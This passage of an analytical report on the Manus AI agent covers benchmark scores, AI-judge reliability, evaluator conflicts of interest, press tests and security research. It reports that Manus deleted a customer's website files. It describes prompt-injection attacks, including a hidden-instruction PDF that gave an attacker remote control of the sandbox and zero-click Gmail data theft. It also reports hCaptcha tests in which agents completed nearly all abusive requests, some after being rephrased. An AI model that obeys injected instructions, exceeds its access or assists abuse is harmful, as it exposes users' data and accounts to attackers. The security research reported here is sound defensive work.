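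The second test was closer to the jobs Manus's customers gave it. In December 2025, *AgentIF-OneDay* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Manus 1.5, the version just before the one Meta bought, against ChatGPT agent, Genspark and MiniMax's agent on 104 tasks from work, study and daily life. Genspark, like Manus, ran on other companies' models, while MiniMax, a Chinese company, develops its own.

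Just over half of the tasks specify a procedure. In one, the agent has to confirm the venue and dates of a conference in San Diego from several sources and look for its schedule before planning a cheap trip and a fast trip from New York. A quarter of the tasks depend on rules the agent must find in a file. For example, a user with an old iPhone wants the cheapest way to get a new one, and the agent has to work out the total cost from a PDF of trade-in values and phone plans. The rest involve changing existing work, such as rearranging an event floor plan to meet requirements listed in a spreadsheet.

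The researchers divided each task into small criteria that a result either meets or does not. There were 767 in all, and about a quarter of them were penalties for serious mistakes. The score for each task is:

max(0, points earned − penalty points) ÷ maximum points

Suppose the organiser's spreadsheet of twelve pools were worth 10 points. An agent that earned 8 for the prices, hours and sorting but lost 3 for inventing a pool would score (8 − 3) ÷ 10, or 0.5. The overall score is the average across all 104 tasks. An agent could therefore reach Manus's 0.645 without getting any task entirely right, which is one reason that score is so much higher than the 2.5% on the freelance projects.

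| | Manus 1.5 | Genspark | ChatGPT agent | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.645 | 0.635 | 0.626 | 0.562 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.731 | 0.663 | 0.687 | 0.623 |
| Negative constraints | 0.529 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.588 |
| Following a stated procedure | 0.661 | 0.577 | 0.606 | 0.525 |
| Finding rules in a file | 0.610 | 0.719 | 0.613 | 0.510 |
| Changing existing work | 0.646 | 0.681 | 0.689 | 0.717 |
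| Tasks with attached files | 0.646 | 0.691 | 0.666 | 0.603 |
| Tasks without attached files | 0.644 | 0.551 | 0.566 | 0.502 |
| Average time | 8 min 20 s | 8 min 4 s | 11 min 5 s | 23 min 36 s |

Manus led Genspark by 0.010, which over 104 tasks is equivalent to Manus getting a perfect score on one task where Genspark got zero. The researchers gave no margin of error. If an agent's scores on individual tasks typically differed from its average by 0.3, the margin of error on that average would be about 0.06 either way, and the first three agents would be effectively tied. MiniMax was far enough behind that it probably performed worse.

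Manus did best on stated procedures and on tasks without files, and it had the highest score for factual accuracy. That accuracy would be useful for a research report, although Manus still lost more than a quarter of the marks for facts. It came third on the 62 tasks with attached files. It came last at changing existing work, so a customer who mostly wanted an agent to revise documents might have done better with any of the other three.

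Manus's lowest score was for negative constraints, which are instructions about what not to do. It got 0.529, while Genspark and ChatGPT agent both got 0.824. A weakness here could be serious for customers who need an agent to leave something out, but the difference may come from only five criteria. The four agents' scores match 9, 14, 14 and 10 out of 17, though a test with a larger multiple of 17 criteria could also give the same scores.

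Manus had a clearer advantage in speed. It took about as long as Genspark, three-quarters as long as ChatGPT agent and about a third as long as MiniMax.

### An AI judge and a second set of scores

*AgentIF-OneDay* used an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, to mark the results. The model could search the web to check facts and look at web pages as a user would see them. It agreed with human markers on 80.1% of a sample of 171 criteria. Much of the disagreement was over matters of taste, such as whether a text was concise or a design looked good.

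If the rate was the same across the whole test, Gemini and a human would have disagreed on about 150 of the 767 criteria. Manus's lead over Genspark was equivalent to only seven or eight criteria. Many of the errors would cancel out, but a slight bias in Gemini's grading toward one agent's style could have been enough to change the ranking.

The Center for AI Safety's AI judge for the freelance projects gives another reason for caution. The center tuned the judge to match human decisions on four earlier agents, including Manus 1.6 Max. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while human judges passed 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but two were far apart from the rest, whereas the top three agents in *AgentIF-OneDay* were almost level. However, small yes-or-no criteria are probably easier to judge than whole freelance projects.

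The researchers also published separate scores for work, life and study. They called Manus "the ultimate life assistant" because it came first in the life category. The category scores don't fit the overall results. The table weights the category scores by the number of tasks in each category and puts the overall scores on the same scale of 100.

| Agent | Work, 62 tasks | Life, 18 tasks | Study, 24 tasks | Weighted average | Overall score |
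|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genspark | 71.9 | 67.9 | 71.2 | 71.0 | 63.5 |
| Manus 1.5 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 64.4 | 69.5 | 64.5 |
| ChatGPT agent | 72.2 | 69.7 | 59.3 | 68.8 | 62.6 |

The weighted averages of the work, life and study scores are 5 to 7.5 points higher than the overall scores, and they put Genspark first. The scores for procedures, files and changes do average to the overall scores. The researchers may have calculated the work, life and study scores differently, perhaps without subtracting all the penalties. Until someone explains the difference, the overall scores are the better guide, and the claim about Manus as a life assistant has little support, because it depends on 18 tasks and on scores that are inconsistent with the overall ones.

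### Rented models against OpenAI's own

Manus, Genspark and OpenAI's agent nearly tied at the top, even though Manus and Genspark used other companies' models while OpenAI had trained its agent with reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded from this that basic agent ability had become a commodity that application companies could buy with the model, and that products would increasingly compete on how well they served particular users.

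The first part of this claim is well supported for the products on sale in December 2025. The freelance projects also support it, since Manus completed at least as many as ChatGPT agent in every version that Scale tested. MiniMax's last place also suggests that a company with its own model did not necessarily have a better agent.

But only one of the three leading products, OpenAI's, came from a company that trained its own model, and it was five months old. The other two may have matched it because they rented newer models. The test can't separate that effect from the quality of Manus's scaffolding, so it doesn't show whether Manus was only a wrapper.

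The tie also may not have lasted. Every entry above Manus on the Remote Labor Index in July 2026 used a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the newest ran in those companies' own programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. These entries had larger budgets, which makes the comparison unfair to Manus, but application companies no longer had the highest published score.

### Links between the evaluators and Manus

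Both tests came from organisations with financial links to Manus or Meta. *AgentIF-OneDay* is a project of xbench, which the venture capital firm HongShan, also known as Sequoia China, launched in May 2025, according to TMTPOST's *Sequoia China Launches xBench, a New AI Benchmarking Tool* (2025). Fortune had reported in March that Chinese media named HongShan as an investor in Manus's parent company. If HongShan still held a stake in December, it stood to profit from Meta's purchase.

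This matters because the result was close. The people who ran the test chose the tasks, the competitors and the AI judge, and an innocent change to any of these could have put Genspark or ChatGPT agent first. A firm that invests in application companies would also welcome the finding that such companies could match OpenAI. There is no evidence that anyone adjusted the test to help Manus, and the published scores include its poor result on negative constraints. The researchers released their code and data, so others can check the tasks and the marking, but they can no longer repeat the comparison exactly because the agents have changed.

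Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in June 2025 and recruited its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Fortune (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) puts Meta's stake at 49% and reports that Wang then led Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang is a senior author of the Remote Labor Index, for work done at Scale, and he publicly welcomed the Manus team to Meta on the day the acquisition was announced.

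The timing makes favouritism unlikely in the October result. Manus did its work for the test between June and September, and Meta reportedly agreed to buy the company after about ten days of talks in December. The score of 2.5% was also weak publicity for Manus, and the researchers checked every success by hand. The index may have helped bring Manus to Meta's attention, though neither company appears to have confirmed this.

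The test of 1.6 Max deserves more suspicion because Scale's evaluators were judging a product that Meta, Scale's largest outside investor, was about to buy or already owned. They can't have started before 15 December, when Manus released that version. It scored one project higher than its predecessor, a gain that a single generous decision could have produced. Still, the same leaderboard put Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of it, which Meta would not have wanted.

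## What reporters, customers and security researchers found

The best-known press tests of Manus date from March 2025, just after the company opened it to people with invitation codes. Customers and security researchers later found problems that the benchmarks did not test for, such as damage to a customer's website and instructions to the agent hidden in documents.

### Press tests at the launch

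In *Everyone in AI is talking about Manus. We put it to the test*, which MIT Technology Review published the week after the launch, a reporter gave Manus three tasks: list journalists who cover Chinese technology, find a two-bedroom home in New York for under $900,000, and nominate people for the magazine's list of innovators under 35. For the first task, Manus named five journalists and expanded the list to 30 only after the reporter pressed it to be consistent. Someone who didn't know the field could have taken the five for a complete answer. The reporter encountered crashes and overloaded servers but found Manus "highly intuitive" and promising.

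TechCrunch had less success. Its reporter, quoted by the blogger Belshaw, asked Manus to order a fried chicken sandwich from a well-rated restaurant that delivered to the reporter's address. Manus crashed after about ten minutes. On the second attempt it found a suitable sandwich but could not place the order or provide a checkout link. It also failed to book a flight from New York to Japan.

Belshaw pointed out that all three examples in Manus's promotional video were rankings, of people, property and stocks. An agent can finish a ranking by itself, but it can place an order only if another company's website accepts every step.

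A reviewer for the United Nations University's *Beyond Chatbots* waited nearly a month for access and then asked Manus for a report on Llama 4, a model Meta had just released. The reviewer watched, "somewhat mesmerized", as Manus opened web pages, read research papers and compared technical details without further instructions. Watching the agent lets a user notice when it opens the wrong page, but takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

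The crashes and overloaded servers were probably temporary. In an October test by the security company hCaptcha, described below, Manus finished all 18 tasks that counted.

Incomplete work was a more lasting problem. Manus itself wrote in October that a single agent tends to rush the later items on a long list, and offered Wide Research as the solution. Users also still had to help with orders in December, though by then this was partly deliberate, because Manus required them to enter payment details themselves.

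No major outlet appears to have published a similar hands-on test of version 1.5 or 1.6. The closest substitute is *AgentIF-OneDay*, the December benchmark of everyday tasks, in which version 1.5 scored about the same as its main competitors.

### Paying for work that failed

Manus charged for finished tasks even if the result was useless, so a customer who had to try several times could pay much more than expected.

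For example, the wedding web page in the company's list would cost $1.80 at December's price. If each attempt had an even chance of producing a usable page, customers would need two attempts on average and pay $3.60. One in eight would still have no usable page after spending $5.40 on three attempts. In practice, a second attempt might cost less because the agent could repair the first page instead of starting again.

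A reviewer on the website Botcrawl reported that Manus deleted files from the reviewer's website and broke media in WordPress, the software that ran it. The reviewer then spent hours working out what was missing. Manus's support staff refunded some of the credits as a "one-time courtesy" and said that AI-generated content involves uncertainty. When the reviewer asked for money instead, support said it had issued a refund, but the reviewer says it never arrived.

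This is one side of a dispute, and it is unclear which version of Manus the reviewer used. The reported damage is plausible, though, because the sandbox protected the customer's laptop but not a website the customer had let the agent access. Manus kept earlier versions of the applications it built and hosted, but the owner of an outside website had to rely on other backups. The word "courtesy" suggests support did not think the company's promise to refund technical failures applied.

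The Botcrawl reviewer found similar complaints online and concluded that the experience was not rare. Online reviews can't show how common it was, because the people who write them are not a random sample of customers. For example, if 1% of 900 satisfied customers and 10% of 100 dissatisfied customers wrote reviews, there would be nine good reviews and ten bad ones.

Manus's growing revenue does not settle the question either, because new customers may have replaced disappointed ones.

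### Prompt injection

A foundation model receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as parts of the same text. The scaffolding can label where each part came from, but the model may still follow an instruction on the page as if the user had given it. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts such an instruction in a page, email or file that an agent is likely to read. The text can be tiny or white so that people don't notice it.

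Suppose one of the twelve pools' websites has a hidden instruction to report that all the other pools have closed. A chatbot that obeyed it would give the swimming club's organiser a wrong answer, which she might recognise as wrong. An agent with access to her email and a command line could also obey instructions to send the club's membership list to a stranger or run a program the attacker had chosen, and she might not find out.

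Stealing data this way requires an agent that reads material from outsiders, has access to private information, and can send information out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". *Manus Agent Security Risks*, a profile by the security company Adversa AI, concludes that Manus met all three conditions in its ordinary configuration.

A customer could lower the risk by removing one of the conditions. If the organiser researched pools in a new task with no uploaded files, saved logins or connected accounts, an attacker would find little to steal. But Manus was most useful for personal work when it had access to those accounts.

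### Attacks on the sandbox and connected accounts

The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Manus in Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet*. He asked the agent to summarise a PDF that contained hostile instructions. The agent followed them without ever asking the user for approval, and gave Rehberger remote control of its sandbox, including any documents, code and passwords there.

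Rehberger told Manus about the problem on 1 June 2025 through the ordinary support address, the only contact he could find. They corresponded, but when he published his findings it was still unclear what the company would fix. He recommended that Manus limit which websites the agent could contact, require approval before it opened its machine to outsiders, and warn customers about the worst that could happen.

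By October Manus required the user's approval for sensitive operations and checked outgoing traffic for access keys. Ji did not mention Rehberger's report when describing these measures, so it is not certain they would have stopped the attack. For instance, a check for access keys might not detect a customer's private document.

Requiring approval is not a complete defence either. *The Summer of Johann*, the programmer Simon Willison's review of Rehberger's findings about many companies' products, describes attacks that change an agent's settings so that it no longer asks for approval. Willison also found that an alarming number of companies had not fixed the flaws within 90 or 120 days of learning about them. Manus was therefore not unusual in being vulnerable or in being slow to announce a fix.

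Adversa AI also summarises research by another security company, Aurascape, which found three ways to attack Manus without the user clicking on anything. An attacker could take full control of the sandbox and steal data from a connected Gmail account. Aurascape rated each attack 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws. The summary doesn't say when the tests took place or whether Manus fixed the flaws. It calls the product "Meta Manus", so Aurascape probably published its findings after the purchase was announced.

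The Gmail finding matters more to most customers than control of the sandbox, because Manus could replace a damaged sandbox but could not take back emails that an attacker had already copied.

Adversa AI's scores are less trustworthy than the research its profile cites. It gave Manus 2 out of 15 for its defences, but the same page includes several scores of 5 on a scale that ends at 4. It also recommended running the agent in small virtual machines such as Firecracker, which Manus already did. It found no approval step for individual actions, which conflicts with Ji's account and Manus's documentation but matches what happened in Rehberger's attack.

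Prompt injection was still a problem in October 2026, when *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a way around Manus's guardrails. The attack was on a later version, so it can't show exactly how vulnerable the December 2025 product was, but it fits Ji's view that an application company could not solve the problem alone.

### Browser Operator's permissions

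The Browser Operator extension brought the same risk into the customer's own browser, and it gained more than 40,000 users in its first week. *Manus Rubra* (2025), an analysis by Mindgard, which sells AI security, dates from about a week after the extension's release.

Mindgard found that the extension asked for access to every website, the browser's cookies and its debugger, a tool that lets programmers inspect and control pages. Together these permissions gave Manus's servers almost complete control of the browser. An automated scanner gave the extension the maximum risk score of 100.

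The researchers also used Manus to read login cookies from an unrelated website and upload them elsewhere. This test is more worrying than the list of permissions because it shows that the agent could use those permissions to take login data. But the researchers gave the instructions themselves and did not show that a hostile web page could make the agent do the same, although Rehberger's attack makes that plausible.

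Mindgard compared the design to malware and wrote that the main difference was the company's intentions. The comparison is harsh, since people chose to install the extension, Chrome listed the permissions before installation, and any extension that clicks and types on websites for its user needs extensive access. Mindgard acknowledged that the design was not unique to Manus and that the permissions were not hidden, but doubted that ordinary users understood them.

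Its criticism of the approval step is stronger. Manus asked for permission once per task, and that permission lasted for the whole conversation. The request did not name the websites the agent would visit or limit what it could do there. If the organiser approved a lane booking and later asked about something else in the same conversation, the agent would still have access to her browser. She could stop it by closing its tab, but she would have to notice the problem first.

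In the extension's privacy disclosure on the Chrome Web Store, Manus lists web history, user activity and website content as the data it handles, but does not mention login cookies. The company declares that it does not sell the listed data outside approved uses or use it for unrelated purposes. This promise does not protect customers from an attacker who takes control of the agent.

Mindgard recommended giving agents narrow, time-limited access to one service at a time. Manus's connectors already came closer to this than the extension did. Mindgard published quickly because it considered the risk urgent, which may explain why it did not include a response from Manus or report any fix.

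### Requests a careful agent would refuse

An agent can also cause harm when its own user has bad intentions. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) describes October 2025 tests of five agents on 20 common kinds of abuse, such as resetting another person's password or getting around a paywall. The testers made each request in plain English. If the agent refused, they rephrased the request or tried a simple trick. For each agent, they left out cases that did not apply.

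| Agent | Cases counted | Completed | Refused | Needed more than one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 5 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 2 | 5 |

hCaptcha wrote that Manus "acts like an attacker's assistant". Its results for Claude were just as bad, however, and the other three agents were only slightly more cautious. When they failed, it was usually because they lacked a feature. Manus's approval rules would not have helped in these cases, because the person approving the action was the one who had asked for it.

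hCaptcha's numbers are not entirely clear, because it recorded four cases in which Manus lacked a necessary feature but counted all 18 cases as completed. The company sells software that protects websites from bots, so it benefits when agents look dangerous. It did not state which version of Manus it tested, and version 1.5 came out in the middle of that month. Still, an agent that never refused in 18 cases probably had few protections against this kind of misuse.

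### What Manus disclosed about safety

Manus published very little about safety compared with its larger competitors. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for public information on eight safety topics for each of 30 agents, including protections against harmful actions and the results of safety tests. It found information on only one topic for Manus, which tied with the Chinese company Moonshot AI for the lowest total. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight.

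The index puts Manus in a group of 12 agents that people use mainly through a chat window. Across that group, 42 of 96 entries were empty, so the index had information on an average of 4.5 topics per agent. The number for Manus was well below average, even among these similar products.

Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card describes a system's risks and how its developer tested for them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* called safety disclosure across the industry "dangerously lagging".

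A system card for Claude or another company's model could not replace one for Manus. Rehberger's attack depended on the tools Manus had given the model and on which actions needed approval, and testing the model alone would not have covered either.

The index measures what companies published, not how safe their agents were. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the researchers used only public information up to 31 December 2025 and did not test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Manus could have had protections or run safety tests without describing them publicly. It published its detailed description of the sandbox in January 2026, after the index's cutoff.

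More disclosure did not necessarily mean a more cautious agent. Anthropic's Claude Code had the most complete entry in the index, yet Anthropic's computer-use agent completed every abusive task in hCaptcha's test. The index also lists Claude Code, ChatGPT and Manus among eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns. But when a company publishes its tests, outsiders can at least look for gaps in them, and Manus gave them little to examine.

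Manus had certificates for information security and privacy, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to Adversa AI. To award them, auditors examine how a company manages its systems and protects customers' data. Business customers have good reason to ask for these certificates, but they do not show that the agent can tell its user's instructions from an attacker's.
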